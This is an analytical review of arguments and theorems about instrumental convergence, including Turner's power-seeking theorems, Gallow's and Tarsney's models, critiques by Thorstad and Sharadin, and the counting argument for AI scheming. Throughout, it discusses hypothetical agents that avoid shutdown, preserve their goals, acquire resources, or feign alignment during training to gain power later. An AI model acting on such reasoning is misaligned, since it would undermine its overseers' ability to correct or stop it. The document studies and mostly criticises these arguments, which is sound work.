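The reviewer added that the theorems give substantive, though possibly wrong, predictions about any system that has to use limited resources efficiently, even a bacterium searching for food. Shah agreed with nearly all of this. We can learn something from the theorems if we know which resource a system uses and that it doesn't value the resource for its own sake. Shah was criticising a more abstract argument, which assumes only that a future AI system will be intelligent. We can't work out from that assumption alone what the system would choose in other situations, or what it would count as a waste.

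### Agents that already have goals

Another reviewer thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On this reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and concludes that expected utility is the right mathematics to describe it. Omohundro's early work on AI drives does begin by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. The inference then runs from having goals to maximising expected utility, but the chain of argument requires an inference from maximising expected utility to having goals. The reviewer agreed with Shah that the theorems can't show that an agent has goals.

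Shah answered a similar complaint in the discussion of Grace's article. Shah thinks the usual argument works if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that assumption already gives the agent goals. Shah used to hear people argue, without that assumption, that future systems will be superintelligent and therefore follow the principles of rationality, so we can model them as maximisers, which means they will seek survival and resources and kill us all. Shah gave the example of a talk that left this impression, although the speaker did mention, in a remark that is easy to miss, that the AI was programmed with "objects of concern", which gave it goals.

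Grace then suggested separating two meanings of "having goals". A system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments can help explain how a system might get from weak goals to strong ones, though not how strong the effect is. That leaves a gap between being intelligent and having even weak goals. In 2021, Shah found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a large store of knowledge, wouldn't care about anything. Shah also thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

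### Health points

In the same discussion, Ngo raised the more basic objection that nobody had explained what it would mean for a real machine to maximise expected utility. If we define a system's utility function by its behaviour, Shah's construction applies and every system has one. Grace replied that coherence also depends on the system's actual, internal preferences and beliefs. But Grace tentatively described a preference as whatever tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others, which Ngo thought again defined preferences by behaviour.

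Ngo compared utility to the health points in computer games. A character has a certain number of points, loses some with each injury and dies at zero. We could prove theorems about health points, for example that in a certain class of games it is always better to have more. They bear some relation to real health, since real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it would be odd to ask how many points a real person has. Ngo thinks that talk of expected utility similarly hides our confusion about goals under "a misleading layer of formalism" and makes the arguments look stronger than they are.

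The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo liked the analogy but used it to argue that health points could be useful. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding which patients to treat first would do best to use health points, and that a bullet in the thigh takes about five points from anyone. That would be a great advance in medicine, even if nobody could yet define "damage". Ngo agreed that it would help doctors set priorities, but said it would not help them build an artificial liver. An engineer who aimed for a liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or digestion, and Ngo thinks that people who design AI systems in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

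Kokotajlo is right that a number can be useful before anyone understands what underlies it. But the imagined health points are useful because the same wound takes the same number of points from different people, which doctors could check. Nobody has offered a comparable regularity for the utilities of AI systems. Another participant, Adam Shimi, hoped to find one by using what we know about how minds work to restrict which utility functions count as goals. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had spent decades trying to match the concepts in our heads to mathematical formalisms, with poor results, though Ngo didn't regard this as decisive.

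### An argument in two parts

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment under Shah's post, arguing that strategies that go in circles score badly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. A system could in theory have an enormous preference for histories full of circular trades, he wrote, but training would eliminate that preference. He pointed to the agents that hacked Hugging Face, which carried out the hack instead of developing strange preferences about histories.

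In reply, another commenter divided the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for a reason that the speaker has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to the agent, then a highly competent agent will show the worrying behaviour that instrumental convergence describes.

On this account, Shah is arguing that we need both parts. Part 2 doesn't apply to an agent whose only desire is to avoid planning and act at random, because such an agent can satisfy that desire perfectly without acquiring anything. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had just given a good reason for part 1, since developers do train AI systems on results. They do so most directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check determines whether the system's answer is correct. But the commenter also thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume part 1 without argument in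 his earlier writing.

There are other arguments for part 1. Byrnes, a safety researcher, lists three reasons to expect an AI that ruthlessly pursues outcomes, and thinks all three are broadly right. The first is competition between AI systems, which may favour those that pursue only results. The second is competition inside a single system, where a drive towards some outcome may gradually displace habits that interfere with it. The third is training.

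Another exchange under Shah's post was about how far arguments from competition apply to AI systems. The example was a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about making fake money but love to make share prices show funny numbers such as 666. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from them. A critic replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. The response was that this may be true of a market, but whether AI systems will care about outcomes in the first place is still in dispute.

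The commenter who proposed the two parts has a "very strong default expectation" that powerful future AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no airtight theorem establishes this. The reasons for part 1 concern training, competition and what developers choose to build. Even a proof of part 2 would therefore show only that the worrying behaviour is at least as likely as part 1.

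## From having a goal to seeking power

Statement 4 of the chain is that a system that pursues a goal also seeks power as a means to that goal. The idea comes from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) and from Bostrom's 2012 article and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both writers expect an advanced AI to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants.

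Bostrom's definition concerns means that "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations. From this Bostrom infers that these means "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's book goes further and suggests that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, though Bostrom hedges this claim by writing only of "the outlines of an argument for fearing" such an outcome. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that everyone on Earth dying "is the obvious thing that would happen".

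### Useful, but not worth getting

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between a means being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent will pursue a useful means only if it notices the means, is able to use it, and prefers the plan that includes it to every other plan. A chess program would win more games on a faster processor, but it doesn't represent processors and has no move that would get it one.

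A system that meets the first two conditions can still fail the third. Suppose an AI system has ten hours to work on one of ten jobs, and values only the amount of work it finishes. A second computer would speed up nine of the jobs by 25 percent and double the speed of the tenth, which is calculating digits of pi. The computer therefore helps with every job, but the system needs three hours to get it. If one unit is the work that the system does in an hour without the extra computer, its options look like this:

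| | Each of the nine ordinary jobs | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten hours without the computer | 10 | 10 |
| Start with the computer, free of charge | 12.5 | 20 |
| Spend three hours getting it, then work for seven | 8.75 | 14 |

For nine of the ten jobs, the best plan is to leave the computer alone. But if the system could get it in one hour, even the ordinary jobs would yield 11.25 units, and the best plan for all ten would be to get it. The same is true if getting the computer still takes three hours but the deadline is a hundred hours away, since an ordinary job then yields about 121 units with the computer and 100 without. If trying to get it also carries a 20 percent chance that the operators shut the system down with nothing finished, the expected yield falls to 97, and leaving it alone is again the best plan for nine of the ten jobs. The computer is useful for every job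 in all of these cases, but the forecast of whether the system will try to get it depends on how long that takes, the deadline and the risk of being shut down.

A common reply is that getting resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about desires that we supposedly know nothing about. This answer is only partly convincing, because time spent getting the computer is a drawback for all ten jobs, and a more capable system would probably need less of it. But such a system may also have better ways of doing the job without the computer, so the two options still have to be compared case by case.

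### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the forecast by imagining a perfectly rational, superintelligent agent called Sia. We know so little about Sia's desires that we treat them as random. Each complete way the world could turn out has a number for how well it satisfies Sia. These numbers are independent of one another and vary symmetrically around the same average. Two different choices never lead to exactly the same world, because a complete description of the world includes what Sia chose.

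In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. An option is the best only if Sia prefers it to every other option, so Sia has at most a 50 percent chance of choosing any given option. Gallow also proves that each option has at least a 25 percent chance when there are three options, and at least a 12.5 percent chance when there are four.

Between these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages are rarely very high or very low, so an option with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes. If the values of the outcomes follow a normal distribution, Sia picks the certain option about 40 percent of the time and each of the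 others about 30 percent. Gallow's own illustration with three options gives similar figures of 38, 33 and 29 percent.

The bias towards keeping options open can be much larger. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia waits on the first day four times out of five. With a hundred prizes, it waits 99 times out of 100.

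Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can choose between prizes *a* and *b* tomorrow, but if it changes its desires today, it will certainly choose *a*. It will change them only if it prefers getting *a* with new desires to getting either *a* or *b* with its old ones. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it likes most, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. If it doesn't care whether its desires change, and tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it keeps them three times out of four.

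Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A bias towards more choices is also not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

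A critic of Gallow's paper objected that one-off decisions leave out the point of instrumental convergence, getting into a better position for later, and that none of the models includes anything like acquiring resources. The objection is fair, and it makes the game with the prizes the most relevant of Gallow's results. The same bias would favor a resource that opened up many later choices and closed off few. Gallow's roulette example shows why we can't assume that survival or resources always have this effect.

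Gallow also warns that although these biases make some choices more likely, those choices may still be unlikely. For example, Sia could be more likely to wipe out humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. If it is raining and my umbrella has no holes, opening it promotes my goal of staying dry, so I have a reason to open it. Sharadin reads Bostrom as similarly inferring that, because acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to do it.

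Sharadin concludes that to judge whether an action promotes a goal, we should always compare it with a specific alternative. The obvious definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, doesn't specify what to compare the action with. One possible baseline is doing nothing. But suppose a job applicant will get the job by doing nothing and will lose it by doing anything else, such as sending a follow-up email. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't make success more probable than doing nothing would. Sharadin finds similar problems with two other baselines.

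The argument looks less alarming once the alternatives are specified. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* does promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two. Inferring danger from that comparison is like arguing that we should fear a man called Brett because, whatever he wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. Sharadin suggests, half seriously, that a basic income for AI agents would remove the danger. A reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and having a million would work against someone who wants to be middle-class.

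Sharadin also considers a definition that doesn't use probability, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach gets closer to its goal with each grain it counts, but not by acquiring more energy. This definition blocks Bostrom's argument, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, since agents often prepare for a task before they make any progress on it. Sharadin notes that, for reasons like this, its defenders usually combine it with the probability definition.

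The harder cases are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are open-ended. Even with an open-ended goal, an agent might be better off having extreme resources than moderate ones, but worse off trying to get extreme resources than trying to get moderate ones, because the attempt is harder and can go wrong in more damaging ways.

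Sharadin's examples refute the claim that extreme acquisition promotes almost every goal. They are less helpful for judging how many agents would want extreme resources, because the gum example depends on its deadline. An agent that wanted to be sure of having a stick of gum every day for the next century might benefit from a warehouse and guards.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

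Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Of the items on Bostrom's list, goal preservation looks the easiest to defend. An agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to go on wanting them. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality alone, and Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it *has*.

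In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She spends the first day painting, which serves her goal, and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half-painted, but by then she no longer wants it blue.

A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one unless she keeps that goal. The paper already contained a reply to this objection, which is that an agent that drops a goal fails at it only afterwards, when it no longer has the goal. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the failure comes later.

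For an agent that maximises expected utility, the critic has the stronger argument. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and will run for ten days. On the first day it can switch, at no cost, to wanting cakes instead. If its utility function counts all the paperclips it will ever make, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10, so it must keep the goal. If its utility function counts only today's paperclips, both options are worth 10 and it may do either. Several readers concluded that the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents. One of the authors disagreed, and said the real dispute is about what it means to have a goal. If an agent can have a goal without caring about a future in which the goal is gone, the standard argument doesn't apply to it. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning about survival presupposes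 either some disposition towards self-preservation or a fixed final goal.

The timing problem challenges the claim that goal preservation is required, but not the claim that it is probable. In the same discussion, one of the authors agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and said that the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do. A reader then argued that people will probably build systems that protect their goals, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. The author found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence not too different from humans and present-day AI, whereas Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover even completely alien minds.

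### What an agent would pay for power

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow or Sharadin does. Tarsney defines an agent's power as its ability to influence outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over them. Goals are again random. Gallow treats every choice as leading to different worlds, but Tarsney allows different routes to the same outcome, so one position can offer everything another does and more.

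Suppose one position lets an agent choose outcome A or B, and another lets it choose A, B or C. One time in three, C is its favourite and it prefers the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin. Overall, it picks the more powerful position two times out of three, so power is strictly but not absolutely convergent here. But if the second position has even a slight disadvantage, an agent that doesn't want C will choose the first, and the chance of picking the second drops from two thirds to just under one third. A slight disadvantage is less likely to outweigh a larger gain in power. An agent that can move from one possible outcome to a choice of ten benefits nine times out of ten.

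Power becomes absolutely convergent if the stronger position improves on the weaker one in every direction. Say there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. In the stronger position, those figures are 90 percent and 5 percent. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the stronger position and would run some risk to reach it. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 would accept up to a 33 percent risk of failure. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would accept only about 16 percent, because it already has an 80 percent chance of being satisfied.

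This gives some support to Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and an agent that survives can usually get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. So does information, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. Tarsney admits that these arguments are idealised. The argument about survival would fail in Gallow's framework, because surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, and Sia might prefer to be destroyed. Real choices also tend to involve trade-offs, where each option rules out something that another allows.

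Trade-offs limit what we can predict, because we often can't say which of two positions is more powerful without knowing more about the agent's goals. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have one of two kinds of influence over them. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. A *boost* lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

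| | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto and the hard-to-please agent wants the boost. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can avoid this problem. If we know only that an agent's goals are random, in some situations instrumental convergence gives no information about what it will choose.

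These differences matter much less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would give both agents in the table everything they want, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Whether an agent would gamble for it still depends on what the agent would otherwise have. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent whose prospects are worth 0.3 should try whenever its chance of success is above 30 percent, while one whose prospects are already worth 0.95 should try only above 95 percent. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more if future AI agents will have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

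An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking any from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, several friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. The probability that an AI agent will tend to seek power doesn't have to be close to 1 to be worrying, though. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance for the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough. But that figure is an illustration, and Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

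## From most possible goals to the goals of trained systems

The best-known proofs that power serves most goals come from research on reinforcement learning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) showed that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. "Most" here is a count of possible reward functions, so to make a forecast about trained systems we also need to know how likely training is to produce each one.

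### Markov decision processes and power

The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, which are small mathematical worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and chooses an action there. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 that arrives *k* steps from now is worth γ*ᵏ*, so with γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away is worth an eighth as much as an immediate one. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

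Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If *V*\*(*s*) is the best expected total that the agent can get from state *s* under a reward function *R*, then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An action seeks power if it leads, on average, to states with more power than another action does.

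This definition of power depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function in the distribution rewards being switched off, the agent has the most power when it is off.

### One end state against three

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One takes it to an end state A, where it stays forever. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can move to end state B, C or D and stay there forever. If the agent is patient enough, only the reward of the end state matters.

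Suppose we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the hub is the optimal choice with probability 3/4. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the best of three. For other distributions, the hub's power and its probability of being optimal may differ. The hub's advantage also depends on the agent's patience. An agent with γ near 0 compares A's reward with the hub's own reward and chooses each half the time.

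The theorem is based on counting rearrangements of rewards, so it doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the hub's end states gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second, so "most" could in principle mean exactly half.

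The proof swaps the rewards of A and B. Whenever A has the highest reward, the swap makes the hub the better choice. No two arrangements of rewards become the same after the swap, so the arrangements that favour A can't outnumber those that favour the hub. This works because the hub's options include a copy of what A offers, under another name.

Shutdown resembles A, because an agent that is off stays off. In Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. So most reward functions favour staying alive, including most that are unrelated to the game's usual score.

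Turner and colleagues write in a footnote that their "most" gives every rearrangement the same weight, although some may be likelier than others to occur in practice. How much this matters is easy to see at the fork:

| How the four rewards come about | Chance that the hub is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| A has its own reward; B, C and D share a single one, drawn from the same distribution | 50% |
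| A's reward is always 0.9; the others are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 27% |
| Each ordering with A on top is twelve times as likely as each other ordering | 20% |
| A's reward is always 0.1; the others are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 99.9% |

The fork and the hub are the same in every row. The third and fourth rows might describe developers who try to make the system accept shutdown and usually succeed. The last row might describe developers who don't think about shutdown and reward the system only for finishing tasks, which it can't do while it is off.

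### Detours, ways back and chance

An optimal agent does not always head for the state with the most power. Turner briefly thought it did, until Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out the mistake. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's correction, uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career but also allows the student to attend college afterwards. The trade school gives the student more power, since all three careers remain open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, a student who doesn't want to waste time goes straight to college two times out of three. Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out the states with the most power.

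The theorems are most informative about choices that can't be undone. Suppose we add a door that leads from the hub back to the fork. An agent that wants A can now visit the hub and return, so entering the hub commits it to nothing. We can still infer from the theorem where most reward functions lead the agent in the end, but no longer which action it takes first. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most reward functions don't make it stay in that exact spot forever, but it may well pass through. Shutdown is different because the agent can't return from it. One critic complained that readers have to work through about 20 definitions to discover such restrictions, and that informal summaries made the theorems look more impressive than they are.

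The swapping proof also may not apply when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the hub has three exits, and each leads by a coin toss to one of two end states: B or C, B or D, or C or D. None of these exits leads to a certain outcome, so the hub no longer contains a copy of A and the proof doesn't apply. With rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0, the agent should now choose A whenever its reward is 10 or 9, which reduces the hub's share from 18 orderings to 12. Turner and colleagues cover some worlds with chance, but they acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the required symmetry hard to find. Tarsney makes the general point that a result that relies on substantial assumptions about the environment gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

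The agent in these theorems also follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes settings, such as a utility function or the rewards developers use in training, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to the hub if, whenever the settings lead it to choose A, we can rearrange them so that it chooses the hub. If there are *n* such rearrangements for every case, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit lead to the hub as to A. At the fork, we can swap A's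 reward with that of B, C or D, so *n* is 3, which matches the 18 orderings that lead to the hub and the six that lead to A.

Some retargetable procedures are very simple. One example is a dial with six positions that sends Pac-Man into the ghost only in position 1. A procedure that chooses the ghost whatever the settings is not retargetable.

A training method can fail the condition by being too weak. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explored so poorly that its agents never left the first room, and rearranging the rewards for items would not have changed that. Now suppose a better method can explore four rooms, with a key in the first and a sword in a later one. An agent that stays in the first room must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two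 rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train systems for many different tasks. They conclude that, once methods are good enough, most settings of the reward function will produce power-seeking agents.

This removes a serious limitation, but the conclusion is still about most settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. A method that can train an agent to do almost anything can also train it to do what its developers want, if they can specify it. Turner and Tadepalli list an AI aligned with human interests among the cases where their results are no cause for concern.

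### Five challenges

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using power-seeking theorems in an argument for catastrophe. The first, which Thorstad calls *premise shifting*, is that the argument requires agents that pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, whereas the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent can do both without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

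Another challenge, the *wise fool problem*, is that the agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models represent them as simple reward-seekers that can't consider reasons against doing so. This seems less damaging than the other challenges, because the theorem of Turner and colleagues covers anything that behaves optimally for some reward function over states, however sophisticated its thinking. That includes an agent with refined moral views, if those views can be expressed as rewards for states.

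But such an agent is only one of many in the count, which leads to the challenge Thorstad calls *amorality*. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. There are 24 ways to rank these four acts by value, and helping comes first in only six. No one would conclude that a person with ordinary morals has a 75 percent chance of harming her.

*Designer neutrality* is the complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system. Thorstad finds the same problem in an earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. Their agent divides its resources among regions of a universe, and it takes resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them elsewhere. If it gives the region where humans live a low weight, the humans lose everything. But the weights come from outside the model, and Thorstad asks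 why designers wouldn't simply give the human region a large weight. The same theorems would then describe an agent that takes resources from other regions and brings them to the humans. Designers may find it difficult to instil the right weights in a real system, but the theorems don't show this.

Thorstad's remaining challenge is *threat durability*, or whether the danger has an easy fix. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. At the fork, if we replace A with nine such states, the hub leads to the best of the twelve end states only 3 times out of 12. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument can either accept this result, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or reply that a sensible agent would regard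 all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it requires defenders to give up the count and investigate what agents actually value.

Dreamland is a good objection because it doesn't assume anything about how well designers do their job. The difference between one way of being out of action and nine is unimportant, yet it changes the count from three to one in favour of the hub to three to one against it.

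### Only the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to account for training. They consider only the reward functions under which everything the agent does in training is optimal, and call these the *training-compatible goal set*. Their example is CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both consistent with everything the agent did. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

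Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there came up in training, so we can rearrange their rewards without affecting how well a goal fits the training. Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so this reward must be larger than that of any state to which a sufficiently patient agent could keep returning. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the larger one repeatedly by staying on. With *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown. That is three quarters for three states and 99 percent for 99 states.

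Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result: the agent learns a goal, this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training, the world is finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and it cannot get from the new situation back to any state it met in training. The random draw matters most for a forecast, because it amounts to assuming that nothing the agent learned in training affects how it values unfamiliar states.

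Turner objected to that assumption in a comment under the post that presented the result. Researchers had trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. They then put the cheese elsewhere. The goals compatible with this training include reaching the bottom left corner of every new maze, and the vast majority of them would send the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right. But the trained mouse tended to go to the top right and look for cheese once it was there, as Turner had predicted before seeing the results. This behaviour would have been very unlikely if training picked a compatible goal at random.

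Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, but said we may still be able to predict that the agent will seek power. She argued that the motivations Turner described might well lead to power-seeking, since power helps with so much of what training rewards. She also said that the result wasn't meant to apply to language models. Turner replied that power-seeking does follow if the assumptions hold, but denied that they are probable.

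The result can hold even if goals are not chosen at random. Suppose training is at most *k* times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as any one of that goal's *n* counterparts. Then, ignoring ties, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + *k*). If *n* = 99, this lower bound is about 91 percent when *k* = 10 and about 9 percent when *k* = 1,000. Krakovna's prediction can therefore hold when training favours shutdown considerably, but not without limit, and the theorem does not determine *k*. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to make *k* as large as possible.

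Turner became an even harsher critic of this work than Thorstad. In comments under the same post, Turner wrote of regretting each of the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking theorems, and of sometimes fantasising about retracting one or both papers. Turner's reasons included the word "reward", which misleadingly suggests something the trained system wants, and the reliance on optimal policies. A critic had once told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and Turner later admitted having been "very wrong to disagree". But in the discussion with Krakovna, Turner still considered the probability of power-seeking reasonably large, though not for the reasons in the theorems.

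### Counting schemers

Many arguments about AI make the same inference without mathematics. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes their general form: there are many more Xs than Ys in some space of possibilities, so "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we should expect an X. The most disputed example is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). The report defines a *schemer* as a model that behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

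The argument is that a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-range goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, because pretending to be aligned would help it survive training and pursue that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

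Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published in February 2024. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Suppose we train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million pairs. A function that fits all 992 can give any answers to the rest. There are 19,999 possible sums, so if we picked such a function at random, its chance of getting a given new sum right would be about 1 in 20,000. We should then expect, by counting, that the network will memorise its examples and fail on everything else. But networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

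The example refutes the claim that training usually produces whatever kind of function is most common. It doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, and Turner, who relied heavily on the example in a 2024 memo, acknowledged this. Turner concluded that counting arguments give practically no evidence that today's methods, scaled up, would produce schemers. In the memo, Turner also claimed to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because of the two papers on power.

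One reply from defenders of the argument was that researchers had to work hard to find networks and training methods that generalise well. Before that work succeeded, they argued, people were right to worry about overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same work for scheming. This is a fair reason to take less comfort from the arithmetic example. But it doesn't support the counting argument, because the success of that work shows that the outcome depends on the method rather than on the number of bad functions.

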